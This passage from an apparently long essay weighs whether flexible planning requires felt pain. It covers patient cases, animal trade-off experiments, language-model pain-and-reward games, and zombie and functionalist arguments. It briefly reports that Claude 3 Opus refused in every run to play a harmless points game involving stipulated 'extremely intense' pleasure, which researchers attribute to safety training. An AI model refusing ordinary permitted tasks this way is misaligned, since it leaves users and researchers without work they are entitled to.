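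Block's objection applies here too. The seizure stopped these people from using information in reasoning, which is enough to explain why they became inflexible, whether or not they still had experiences. A gap in memory shows only that the brain didn't store what happened. People forget most of their dreams, and the piano student might likewise have heard the music and forgotten it.

The walker's behaviour also seems fairly flexible. To get through a busy street, he had to respond to people who weren't there the day before. If he really was unconscious, he could do more without experience than Searle's conclusion suggests. Otherwise, the case isn't evidence of what people can do without experience.

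### Awake but inactive

People with akinetic mutism hardly move or speak, but they aren't paralysed and may follow others with their eyes. The cause is often damage to the anterior cingulate cortex and nearby parts of the frontal lobes, or to deeper regions connected to them.

Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who fell into this state after a stroke and had largely recovered a month later. She said she had been able to follow conversations but had nothing to say, and that nothing had mattered to her. She hadn't been upset about it. Unlike someone who is conscious but completely paralysed, who may be desperate to communicate, she apparently didn't try.

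She remembered the conversations, so she had access to at least some of what people said and was almost certainly conscious at the time. But she seems to have lost her motivation, so experience and access aren't enough to make someone act.

Defenders of the necessity claim can say that she lost the kind of experience they care about, because nothing felt good or bad enough to act on. But as with pain asymbolia, the damage may have affected an underlying process that normally produces both the feeling and the action. Drugs that mimic dopamine, a chemical important for motivation, have helped some patients speak and move again. This shows that the process depends on dopamine, but we can't tell whether the drugs restore action by restoring feeling or restore the two separately.

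### Losing experience and access together

Nearly all of these cases have the problem that Block identified. When researchers mask a symbol, people don't experience it, but they also can't describe it, remember it or reason about it. To find out which loss matters, we would need to study people who had lost only the experience or only these abilities.

It may be impossible to confirm that someone has an experience they can't use or report. In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), Cohen and Dennett imagine that surgeons disconnect the brain's colour areas from everything else but leave the activity inside them unchanged. The patient would look at a red apple and sincerely say that it had no colour. Yet if experience depended only on the activity in those areas, the patient would still be experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett conclude that no experiment could confirm or refute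 a theory on which experience is separate from all the functions that let people use and report it. They think such theories aren't scientific, and that being conscious of something consists in having the right kind of access to it.

This argument does not rule out separate experiences, because scientists often accept things they can't observe directly when a well-tested theory implies them. Block thinks a theory of consciousness could be trusted in the same way. But Cohen and Dennett are right that people's reports can't settle the question by themselves, and almost all the human evidence relies on reports.

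The evidence gives some support to a biological requirement. In awake people, the ability to use information flexibly usually goes together with awareness of that information, and some of the best-known exceptions have failed to replicate. Finding a person with superblindsight would greatly weaken that support. But even a perfect correlation would only cover awareness of symbols, faces and obstacles, and the title question is also about felt badness. A direct test would have to stop people from feeling an injury as bad while leaving them able to plan and their brains able to evaluate the injury. General anaesthesia can't provide this test because it stops planning as well as the feeling.

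## What trade-offs between pain and reward show about feeling

Researchers can't observe an animal's feelings, but as Walters (2018) notes in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, they can test how a pain-like state affects its motivation. One way is to measure what the animal will give up to avoid an injury.

A motivational trade-off looks like better evidence of pain than a reflex does. If an animal puts up with more heat when the food is sweeter, it is combining information about the harm with information about the food, not simply withdrawing from heat. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* argues that trade-offs reveal central decision-making and enough cognitive capacity to make pain likely. The people in Cabanac's cold room also felt the cold, and their discomfort seems to explain why they eventually stopped playing. By analogy, if another animal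 behaves in much the same way, perhaps it does so for the same reason.

### Rats, crabs and bees

*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reviews the main animal experiments, beginning with Cabanac's work on rats. When rats had to cross a cold tunnel to reach their food, they ate larger meals but made the trip less often. In a later experiment, Balasko and Cabanac gave thirsty rats a drink at the end of a tunnel, and varied the tunnel's temperature and the amount of saccharin in the drink. The rats drank gradually more as the tunnel got warmer or the drink got sweeter. Balasko and Cabanac could then predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness.

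The smooth change suggests that the rats were weighing sweetness against cold. In much older experiments on eating and electric shocks, one motive seemed to switch the other off at a certain point. Cabanac thought the rats kept drinking as long as the experience felt good on balance. But a program that subtracted a penalty for cold from a value for sweetness could produce the same smooth pattern.

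Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Stronger shocks made the crabs more likely to leave, but it took a higher voltage to drive them out if they preferred that kind of shell or could smell a predator. Afterwards, the crabs tended the place where the shock had hit them and inspected the shell. They were also more willing to move to a new shell for 24 hours, whereas a reflex would have ended soon after the shock.

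In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 bumblebees, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40 percent sugar solution. The other two, which were a different colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the bee's group. Each bee foraged first with all the feeders at room temperature, then again after the researchers had heated the first pair to 55 °C.

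In the group where all four feeders held 40 percent sugar solution, the bees took half their feeds from the first pair when it was cool and 30 percent when it was hot, so they tended to avoid the heat. In the other groups, the bees used the hot feeders more when the cool ones were less sweet. The sweetness of the other pair also affected their choices more when the first pair was hot than when it was cool. If heating had no such effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 4 percent of the time, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming.

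The bees seem to have chosen from memory. They had to taste the solution to know how sweet it was, yet their landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last as they gained experience. In a follow-up with only 10 bees, the bees landed in the same pattern even though the feeders were empty during the test. This makes it unlikely that the taste of sugar was just dulling the bees' immediate response to heat. They had to compare what they remembered about the feeders, which takes processing in the brain.

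Brown and Birch caution that other researchers haven't extensively replicated some of these findings. Even if they are all correct, evidence from a much simpler animal raises doubts about what they mean.

### A worm that makes trade-offs

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In a common test, researchers put a band of concentrated glycerol between the worm and the smell of diacetyl, a chemical that usually signals food. The glycerol can kill the worm by drying it out. Worms are more likely to cross a barrier like this if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they haven't eaten for a few hours. Described this way, their behavior is a lot like that of the rats.

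The basic circuit works as follows:

1. A pair of sensory neurons called ASH detects the barrier and sends a signal that favours turning back.
2. Another pair, called AWA, detects the smell and sends a signal that favours going forward.
3. Both signals reach interneurons, which connect sensory neurons to the neurons that control movement. The stronger total wins.
4. Hunger changes the strength of the signals. In a well-fed worm, an interneuron called RIM releases the chemical tyramine, which makes ASH respond more strongly to the barrier.

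Ghosh, Sanders and Hong (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, identified an interneuron that controls whether the worm crosses the barrier by strengthening its response to the barrier, and *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* explains the role of tyramine. Suppose the smell's signal to go forward has a strength of 6 and the barrier's signal to turn back has a strength of 4. If tyramine doubles the barrier's signal to 8 in a well-fed worm, the worm turns back, but a hungry worm without the extra tyramine crosses because the signal stays at 4.

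A real worm's choice depends on its hunger and health as well as what it senses outside. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that worms crossed the barrier more often after six hours without food, but that a gut infection brought their crossing rate back down to that of well-fed worms. The infected worms still approached the smell when there was no barrier, and still avoided the barrier when there was no smell. Hunger makes another pair of neurons, ADF, sensitive to the smell, and these neurons release a moderate amount of serotonin, which encourages crossing. Infection makes them release so much that it discourages crossing. Researchers can still trace much of this process from one neuron to the next.

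The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine raised the worm as a problem for trade-off tests before Brown and Birch wrote their analysis. If a circuit as simple as the worm's can make a trade-off without conscious processing, then making one is weak evidence that an animal feels pain. According to Brown and Birch, Irvine thinks the useful cases crucially involve spatial associative learning, in which an animal learns to connect places with what happens there. The bees seem to be a good example, but Brown and Birch add that the worm may be capable of a form of this learning too. If it is, either Irvine's criterion is too weak or we have some reason to take feeling in worms seriously.

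Irvine's objection assumes that the worm feels nothing. Nobody has proved this, and Brown and Birch allow that it may feel something. They think the more useful lesson is that animals make trade-offs in different ways. The worm reacts to chemicals that touch it, and there is no sign that it represents the food that the smell usually comes from. A hermit crab, by contrast, seems to combine a shell's weight, fit and colour, partly from memory, into an overall judgement of the shell itself.

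### Which trade-offs still count

Brown and Birch consider two other objections. One is that nobody has established a link between trade-offs and consciousness, even in humans. Trade-offs show that the brain processes information about harm centrally, which pain plausibly requires, but brains also do much central processing unconsciously, such as controlling posture. Researchers also don't yet have a reliable way to separate felt from unfelt emotional states in people.

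The other objection is that pain often makes trade-offs worse. People in pain are worse at telling high tones from low ones and keeping track of a sequence of letters. They also take more risks and give too much weight to stopping their current pain. Someone deciding whether to have an operation might think more clearly if they knew about the problem only from a scan. This is a problem for Cabanac's idea that pain exists to help animals make trade-offs.

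Brown and Birch reply that pain might interfere with careful deliberation while driving an older and faster way of choosing. They list several mechanisms that could produce a trade-off:

| How the animal makes the trade-off | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|
| It deliberates about its feelings along with other information | Yes |
| It feels, remembers or imagines several good and bad states, and their relative strength determines what it does | Yes |
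| States compete before they become conscious, and the animal feels and acts on the winner | Yes |
| It follows a habit that it learned from felt rewards and punishments | Yes, while learning |
| Unfelt states suppress one another until one controls behaviour | No |
| It follows a habit that it learned from an unfelt reward signal | No |
| It follows a fixed rule that evolution built in | No |

Some parasitic wasps use the last mechanism. They lay their eggs in other insects and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts to look for another. In some species, the chance that a wasp leaves depends on how many hosts it has found there. On average, this rule balances the value of staying against that of leaving, without the wasp having to weigh the two.

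Experiments could help to tell these mechanisms apart. For example, if present pain draws more attention than remembered pain does, a bee might need more sugar to stay on a hot surface than to choose that surface from memory. A bee that weighs heat by a single stored value should need the same amount in both cases.

Brown and Birch think a trade-off is stronger evidence of feeling if the animal connects good and bad with a representation of the world and combines information from several senses or from different times. They also look for effects on attention and memory, and for a fast, central way of choosing that takes over as the harm gets more intense. They judge that the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features and that the worm's have none. They therefore think the first group provides some evidence of feeling, though it is far from conclusive.

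This is a sensible way to rank the experiments, but a habit learned from felt rewards could look exactly like one learned from unfelt rewards. Brown and Birch's table has no unfelt version of the second mechanism, although the program that chose between the thorns and the detour would be one. The features they favour can therefore rule out a simple contest between reflexes, but they can't by themselves rule out an unfeeling planner.

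### Evidence without a requirement

The trade-offs seen in the animal experiments can be evidence of feeling even if an unfeeling planner could make them too. They are evidence if they are more likely in a creature that feels than in one that doesn't. Smoke is evidence of fire for the same reason, although a smoke machine can also produce it.

Imagine 100 species, of which 30 feel pain and 70 don't. Suppose a demanding test, perhaps like the one with the bees, would find trade-offs in 24 of the 30 that feel pain and in 28 of the 70 that don't. Feeling isn't required to pass, because 28 species pass without it. But 24 of the 52 species that pass do feel pain, so if a species picked at random passes, the chance that it feels pain rises from 30 percent to about 46 percent. If it fails, the chance falls to 6 in 48, or 12.5 percent.

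Suppose we use a much easier test, one that the worm could pass. On this test, 27 of the species that feel pain show trade-offs, and so do 56 of those that don't. A species that passes has a 27 in 83 chance of feeling pain, or about 33 percent, which is hardly more than the 30 percent we started with. The easy test is weaker evidence because unfeeling species pass it almost as often as feeling ones do (80 percent of the time, compared with 90).

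If trade-offs required feeling, only species that can feel would pass either test, so one reliable pass would prove that a species can feel. Someone who accepts the dispensability claim can still treat the bees' behaviour as evidence that bees feel pain, but not as proof.

Nobody knows how often unfeeling animals make trade-offs, because we would first have to know which animals are unfeeling. Brown and Birch suggest checking whether species that make trade-offs also tend to show other possible signs of feeling, such as trace conditioning. If the signs do occur together, that would suggest they have something in common, but we would still need evidence from humans to connect them with feeling.

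### Language models and described pain

Unlike bees, language models learn from text in which people describe pain and what they do to avoid it, and this training can lead them to produce trade-offs between pain and reward.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine language models play a simple game. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the goal of scoring as many as possible. But the researchers told the model that choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain. In one version they rated the pain from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst imaginable, and in another they described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran the game 50 times at each level.

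When the instructions didn't mention pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched to a lower number once the pain passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it didn't rank this as the worst level. In a version that offered pleasure for choosing 2, Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure, and some of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. Keeling and colleagues think its safety training may explain refusals like these.

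These models are now well out of date, but the result is still hard to interpret. Keeling and colleagues describe the usual argument about animals as "same effect, same cause", and it is strongest for animals such as rats, whose brains resemble ours. A language model has no nervous system and no body to protect. It also receives both the points and the pain as text, whereas a bee has to combine heat and sweetness from different senses. The bees' feeder was really hot, but the pain in the game was only described, and choosing 3 did nothing to the model that resembled an injury.

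Keeling and colleagues used a game to avoid relying on what models say about their feelings. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni warn in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) that treating verbal reports as a sign of consciousness could lead people to overestimate it in language models. The game only partly avoids this problem. Human writing contains many examples of people who put up with mild pain for a reward but refuse severe pain, so a model that has learned to continue such writing could make the same trade-off whether or not it feels anything. In terms of the invented example, unfeeling models might pass this test nearly as often as feeling ones.

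Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that the models may represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by pain themselves. They conclude that the models aren't yet serious candidates for sentience, but that the question deserves more research.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tried to make the stakes more relevant to a machine by replacing pain with penalties such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, and pleasure with free time. In 23 of 48 combinations of a model and a type of outcome, they found some statistical link between the outcome's intensity and the model's choices, but they judged the preferences meaningfully coherent in only 5. We might expect this if the models responded to particular wordings and had no stable concern for themselves. The result doesn't show that the models feel nothing, because a creature could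 have feelings and still choose inconsistently.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, also looked inside a small model, Gemma-2-9B-it, as it played the same game. The model almost always avoided the option with pain at every intensity, so it didn't show a graded trade-off. The researchers could perfectly distinguish instructions about pain from instructions about pleasure using the model's internal activity, even in the earliest layers. But the instructions used different words, and a method that only counted words could also tell them apart fairly well.

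Bianco and Shiller then altered that activity to see whether the model's choice would change. The model initially favoured 2 over 3 by 1.25 on their scale. A very strong push towards "pleasure" raised this to about 2.2, and an equally strong push towards "pain" lowered it to about −0.3. Pushing just as hard in a direction that directly favours the digit 2 raised it by about 50, so the internal difference between pain and pleasure had only a small influence on the choice. The push towards "pain" also made the model favour 3, the painful option in the instructions about pain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the activity works as an aversion to pain.

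In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews more recent claims that language models have states with the same role as pleasure and pain. In one study, Ren and colleagues gave models a way to end a conversation. The models tended to use it more in kinds of conversation they rated as less happy, which looks a bit like an animal escaping something unpleasant. Williams points out that a model might have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the low ratings and the exits.

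In another study, Gilg and colleagues found internal activity that tracked how much a model preferred each of several tasks. When they increased this activity for a task, the model became more likely to choose that task, although the same method had no effect in a larger model. Williams considers this the best evidence so far that a language model compares options on something like a common scale. But such a scale doesn't necessarily measure how good or bad the options feel, since a calm chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling much pleasure or displeasure.

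Williams suggests looking for effects that are more specific to valence. For example, people take painkillers to change how they feel, and animals in a bad mood tend to expect the worst from an ambiguous signal. None of the three main studies in the review tested language models for either effect. If a model showed these effects and researchers could rule out role-play, that would be better evidence than a choice between points and the word "pain". It would still leave open whether the model felt anything, because Williams is asking only whether a state plays the role of valence.

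## Thought experiments in which behaviour stays and feeling goes

Philosophers can imagine removing an animal's feelings while leaving everything else about it unchanged, which experimenters can't do, and then ask whether what they have imagined makes sense. These thought experiments are useful for testing conceptual claims about feeling, but people often draw conclusions from them that don't follow.

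### Three views that are easy to confuse

Conscious inessentialism is the view that a creature could in principle perform any intelligent activity without consciousness, even if humans are conscious when they do it. *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (Flanagan and Polger, 1995) defends this view, which Flanagan had defined in an earlier book.

Flanagan and Polger define a zombie as a being that behaves just like us but has no experience. It could be built quite differently from us. The best-known argument about zombies concerns beings that are also physically identical to us. The claim that such beings are possible is much stronger.

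Epiphenomenalism is the view that experience exists but has no physical effects. Thomas Huxley, who held it, compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which does nothing to move the train. On this view, brain activity causes both the pain of a burn and the reach for the cold tap, and the pain plays no part in causing the reach.

Conscious inessentialism doesn't imply epiphenomenalism. The water in Block's hydraulic computer affects what the computer does, even though electrical computers work without water. Flanagan and Polger suspect that consciousness helps people learn and strongly influences what they do, although some other creature might manage without it.

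The reverse doesn't follow either, because something can always accompany a process without contributing to it, as Seth (2008) points out in *Functions of Consciousness*. To adapt one of his examples, a heart like ours can't pump without thudding, but the thud doesn't move any blood. Planning might similarly depend on a brain process that always produces experience, even if the experience didn't help anyone plan. Most defenders of the necessity claim want to say that feeling contributes to planning, and even a perfect correlation between the two wouldn't establish that.

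Flanagan and Polger apply their view to pain. Like Kolodny and colleagues, they ask why an animal would have to feel anything if its sensors could trigger the right actions directly. One possible answer is that the animal has to feel pain to learn exceptions to its usual responses. It should normally run from heat, for example, but it may have to pick up something burning and throw it away to save its group. Flanagan and Polger reply that both computers and people can learn without awareness. They found no credible explanation of why evolution produced conscious creatures instead of equally clever unconscious ones.

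### The zombie argument

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore, consciousness is not physical.

A cook's zombie twin, an exact physical copy that feels nothing, would still snatch its hand from a hot plate, swear, run the cold tap and complain about the pain. Zombies are conceivable if we can't rule them out by reasoning alone. They are metaphysically possible if they could have existed, perhaps in a universe with different laws of nature.

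Chalmers supports the first premise with another thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*. Suppose tiny people take over the work of your neurons and send each other signals by phone, while the rest of your body carries on as usual. It seems at least an open question whether this system would have experiences. If the question is open, Chalmers sees no reason why putting the neurons back should settle it.

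Daniel Dennett replies that people who find zombies conceivable haven't imagined them thoroughly enough. He thinks consciousness is a huge collection of abilities to handle information, and a zombie would have all of them. People can also miss a contradiction in an idea they seem to understand, just as someone can understand what a circle is without realising that the ratio of its circumference to its diameter is irrational. So even if the idea of a zombie seems coherent, that is fairly weak evidence that it is.

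Other critics accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water that isn't H2O, but water is H2O, so such water is impossible. Pain might be a brain process in the same way. Chalmers replies in *The Conscious Mind* that this person has imagined a possible world, where a different liquid fills the lakes, and is wrong only to call that liquid water. The zombie argument requires only that a physically identical world could lack something ours has, whatever we call it. Critics can still insist that such a world is impossible for reasons we can't discover by thinking about it, but Chalmers finds unexplained limits like this bizarre and knows of no other examples.

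The same reasoning also seems to support the opposite conclusion. Keith Frankish describes "anti-zombies", which are physical copies of us that are conscious purely because of their physical properties. They seem conceivable too, but zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, because they are physically identical and if the physical facts are enough to make one conscious, they are enough for the other. Chalmers's best reply is to deny that anti-zombies are really conceivable. That may be correct, but the zombie argument then depends on trusting one intuition about what is conceivable and rejecting another that looks very similar.

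The third premise is easier to accept. Saul Kripke imagined God creating the whole physical universe and asked whether God would have to do anything more to make some of its creatures conscious. If zombies are possible, God would have to do more, so experience is something beyond the physical facts.

### What zombies show about planning

A zombie predicts the outcomes of its actions, compares them and changes course when its circumstances change. This is flexible planning as defined earlier, so anyone who thinks planning conceptually requires experience has to reject the first premise.

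Those who think planning requires consciousness could instead deny that a zombie plans. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* raises the question of whether a being without consciousness could have beliefs or reason about anything. If it couldn't, its behaviour would only look like planning. But if we define planning as requiring experience, we can't use an animal's planning as evidence that it feels, because we would have to know that it feels before we could say it plans.

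Someone who holds that planning *naturally* requires experience can accept the whole argument. Chalmers himself thinks zombies probably can't exist under our laws of nature. If so, an exact copy of the cook's brain would feel the burn. But those laws might connect experience to brains like ours and not to planning in general, so this gives the necessity claim only limited support.

For questions about planning, a functional duplicate is more relevant than a physical one. Suppose we could replace the cook's neurons with silicon chips that did the same jobs. If the resulting being felt nothing, planning wouldn't require feeling. Experience could still be entirely physical, since it might depend on what neurons are made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicalists accept that a merely functional duplicate might lack experience. Even a proof that physical zombies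 are impossible wouldn't show that every planner feels something, because a planner doesn't have to be a physical copy of a human.

### Why do people talk about their pain?

If zombies are possible, physical causes are enough to produce everything they do. Our bodies are physically the same as theirs, so physical causes seem to be enough for us too. It is then hard to see what experience could add to our behaviour, and this leads many people who accept that zombies are possible to epiphenomenalism.

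An epiphenomenalist can say that a brain event causes both a pain and the action that the pain seems to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) compares the pain to a barometer, which falls before a storm without causing it. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm.

William James raised a better objection to epiphenomenalism. Burns are harmful and feel bad, while food is useful and usually feels good to eat. If feelings had no effects, natural selection couldn't have matched them to harm and benefit in this way, and we might just as well have enjoyed burns. Epiphenomenalists can reply that selection acted on the brain's reward system, which makes animals repeat useful actions and avoid harmful ones. They add that "pleasure" simply refers to whatever conscious effect this system has, so pleasure is bound to accompany useful things.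 But this only settles what the word refers to. If the reward system had produced agony, calling it "pleasure" wouldn't have made it less horrible, so the reply doesn't explain why the effect feels the way it does, which is what James asked.

The most serious problem for epiphenomenalism is that experience wouldn't explain what we say about it. Suppose the cook says, "I'm in terrible pain." If the pain has no physical effects, it doesn't cause the cook to say this, and the cook's zombie twin would say the same thing for the same reasons. The twin might also argue that it isn't a zombie, so it is unclear how the cook's words could express any knowledge of the pain.

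Chalmers, who takes epiphenomenalism seriously but doesn't endorse it, replies that our knowledge of our experiences doesn't depend on their affecting us. In his view, the pain is part of the cook's belief about it, so no information has to pass from the pain to the belief. The pain also justifies the belief. The zombie uses the same words as the cook but has a different belief, because it has no pain.

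This may explain how the cook knows about the pain, but not why the cook talks about it. The cook's lips move because of brain activity that would have been the same without any pain. Chalmers admits that this makes the match between what we feel and what we say look like a lucky coincidence. On the epiphenomenalist view, people in another possible universe could say they were in agony while enjoying themselves.

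Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that experience isn't physical but does affect the brain. Sepetyi (2021) thinks the intuitions that zombies are possible and that experience matters to behaviour together support this view, called interactionism. Descartes held a version of it. The forum essay *Zombies! Zombies?* remarks that, on his version, removing a person's mind would leave a body that lurched and groaned instead of behaving as the person had. Interactionism would allow experience to be essential to human planning. But it implies that physical causes alone can't account for everything the brain does, and there is little direct evidence of that.

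If pain is a physical process in the brain, there is no mystery about how it could make the cook speak. But a physicalist then has to explain why pain seems to be more than a physical process.

### The illusionist alternative

Todd Moody argued that a planet of zombies would be recognisable, because zombies would never invent words such as "dream" or "pain". Flanagan and Polger disagree, arguing that zombies that kept walking into trees might start to warn each other, and might use the word "seeing" for pointing their light sensors the right way. If their speech centres were active while they recharged overnight, they might report the results in the morning and call them "dreams".

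They could presumably also use "pain" for the state that makes them protect an injury. It is less clear why they would insist, as many humans do, that this description leaves out how pain *feels*. Chalmers (2018) calls the task of explaining why people say such things the meta-problem of consciousness. What people say, unlike experience itself, is behaviour, so science should be able to explain it.

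Illusionists think that a full explanation of this kind would leave nothing else to explain, because phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. The cook's brain registers the burn, makes it an urgent priority and keeps attention on it. In their view, when the brain monitors its own activity, it misrepresents this state as having a special felt quality. This misrepresentation, rather than a real feel, leads the cook to say that the pain has an awful feel.

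If illusionism is true, nobody has phenomenal consciousness, and we are all zombies in the philosophers' sense. The necessity claim is then false, because people still plan flexibly. We would have to explain what is bad about pain without appealing to how it feels, but injuries would still be harmful and animals could still matter.

Most people find illusionism very hard to believe. If your hand seems to hurt terribly, it is difficult to see what else it would take for it to hurt. An illusionist will say that this "seeming" is just the brain's description of its own state and not a further feeling. That reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up what looks like our best evidence that anyone has experiences at all.

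Chalmers thinks the best arguments for illusionism depend on a physical or functional solution to the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people find consciousness puzzling. He has said he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist, though he is neither. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that such a solution would settle much, because each of the main views can explain the puzzlement in its own way. A physical explanation of the cook's words would fit illusionism, but it would also fit the views that pain is a brain process and that it is a by-product of one.

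### Could a Vulcan act?

Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious, unlike zombies, but nothing feels good or bad to them. They may behave differently from us, whereas "affective zombies" lack the same feelings but match us in function.

Suppose a Vulcan, a being that is conscious but never feels good or bad, burns its palm while cooking. It notices the injury, judges that it will need the hand for its scientific work, and goes to the tap. When a child reaches for the pan, the Vulcan judges that burning the child would be worse and grabs the pan first. If a Vulcan could do this, planning and weighing injury might both require consciousness but not feeling bad.

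Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, warns that Vulcans are easy to imagine incorrectly, because removing pleasant and unpleasant sensations isn't enough. He adapts Fred Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who has had so much anaesthetic that he feels no sensations, but is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan couldn't be pleased about surviving. Smithies also thinks that to feel a desire is to feel pleasure at the thought of getting what you want, or displeasure at the thought of not getting it. The Vulcan cook therefore can't worry about the child or feel any urge to help.

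Once all this is gone, it is harder to see why the cook would move. Kant similarly thought that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about everything around them but not be moved by any of it.

Chalmers replies that people do many routine things without any pleasure. He also cites research by Kent Berridge and others which suggests that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking. This is good evidence that motivation doesn't require enjoyment. But it comes from brains that can produce both wanting and liking, and wanting something might involve an unpleasant restlessness even when getting it brings no pleasure. Chalmers also mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel pain and seems to experience little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. She is at most half a Vulcan, because she has plenty of positive feelings that could motivate her.

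Smithies also argues that nobody has a good reason to act without such feelings. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, but not because he wants to hear anything or enjoys doing it. The man seems to have an odd compulsion and no reason for what he does. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan is different because it *believes* its goals are worthwhile. Smithies objects that this belief would need support from something else. Chalmers replies that we could say the same about beliefs in mathematics, where we accept that the chain of support can end without a feeling.

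Even if Smithies is right about reasons, the man still turns on the radios. As with the regress of reasons, an agent can act without justification. If the program that chose between the thorns and the detour feels nothing, it is hard to see why adding conscious sight and thought would stop it from choosing. Smithies could deny that the program wants anything, but then the dispute is partly about what counts as wanting.

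The human evidence gives less support to the idea that Vulcans could act without feeling. People with pain asymbolia or akinetic mutism can be aware of what is happening and still do nothing about it. But their brain damage may have removed more than feeling, and a Vulcan's brain could be built so that judging its hand to be in danger leads directly to moving the hand.

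## The claim that felt badness and its role in planning are one thing

The Vulcan cook is supposed to judge that its hand is in danger, and act on that judgement, without feeling anything bad. People who accept the identity claim doubt that this is possible. If the judgement held the cook's attention, displaced its other plans and was as hard to ignore as pain, they would say the cook was in pain, because in their view that is all feeling bad is.

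The identity claim can be conceptual or empirical. In the conceptual form, "pain" means whatever state plays a certain role, so anyone who understands the word can work out that a state with that role is pain. In the empirical form, pain turns out to be a certain process, just as water turned out to be H2O even though the word "water" never meant "H2O".

### Pain as whatever plays the role

The philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis defended the conceptual form in the 1960s. Armstrong held that our concept of a mental state is mainly the concept of a state that tends to produce a certain kind of behaviour. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis uses a detective story to explain how a word could get this kind of meaning. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X fired three shots through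 the French windows. The listeners don't know who X is, but they understand the name, because X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If they then learn that Plum did those things, it follows that X is Plum.

Lewis treats our everyday beliefs about the mind as a story of this kind. Everyone knows that burns cause pain, for example, and that people in pain usually try to make it stop. "Pain" names the state that does all this, and the rest of the argument is short:

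1. Pain is the state that plays the pain role (by definition).
2. In humans, a certain brain state plays the pain role (a discovery).
3. So in humans, pain is that brain state.

Something else could play the role in other creatures. *Reduction of Mind* (Lewis, 1994) mentions currents on a silicon chip and even a huge collection of beer cans, though we know enough to rule these out in humans.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argues that this account does not leave out how pain feels. He holds that having a pain and feeling it are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how that state feels.

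### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis tests his view on two imaginary people. One is a Martian who reacts to injuries just as we do but has a hydraulic mind. When you pinch his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid. The other is a human madman who has the brain state that the rest of us have when we are in pain. In him, it causes thoughts about mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to prevent it. Lewis thinks both are in pain.

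The Martian is in pain because its swollen cavities play the pain role. The madman's brain state doesn't play that role in him, so Lewis makes the role relative to a population, usually a species. A state counts as pain in the madman if it plays the pain role in most humans.

Suppose that in one person the usual brain state for hunger has the causes and effects that pain normally has. It occurs when he burns himself, makes him guard the burn, and counts against any plan that would burn him again. By Lewis's rule he is hungry and not in pain, although he weighs injuries as well as anyone. So even on this version of the conceptual claim, an individual could weigh injuries without pain.

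The appeal to a population causes other problems. Suppose a disaster kills everyone except the madman and a few people like him. In most living humans, the state now leads to mathematics and finger-snapping, so it seemingly no longer counts as pain. But the deaths of strangers shouldn't end his pain. We could avoid this result by counting the dead, but other people's brains would still determine how the madman feels. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that definitions based on what is typical in a population are so permissive that we could interpret anyone as being in pain or pleasure, though it doesn't treat this as a reason to give up functional definitions.

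A simpler view is that a creature feels bad exactly when one of its own states plays the right role. This view implies that the madman's state, which doesn't play that role, doesn't feel bad. That seems acceptable, since no such person is known to exist. The closest real cases are people with pain asymbolia, who seem to have lost both the unpleasantness of pain and its role, as the simpler view predicts.

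### Pain as a discovery

Philosophers' usual example of the empirical form is "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are the slow nerve fibres that carry the signals for the second wave of pain, and they stand in here for whatever brain process pain turns out to be. *Materialism and Qualia* compares this statement with "heat is the motion of molecules". On Saul Kripke's theory, if either statement is true, it is necessarily true, so if both are true, there couldn't be heat without moving molecules or pain without C-fibres firing.

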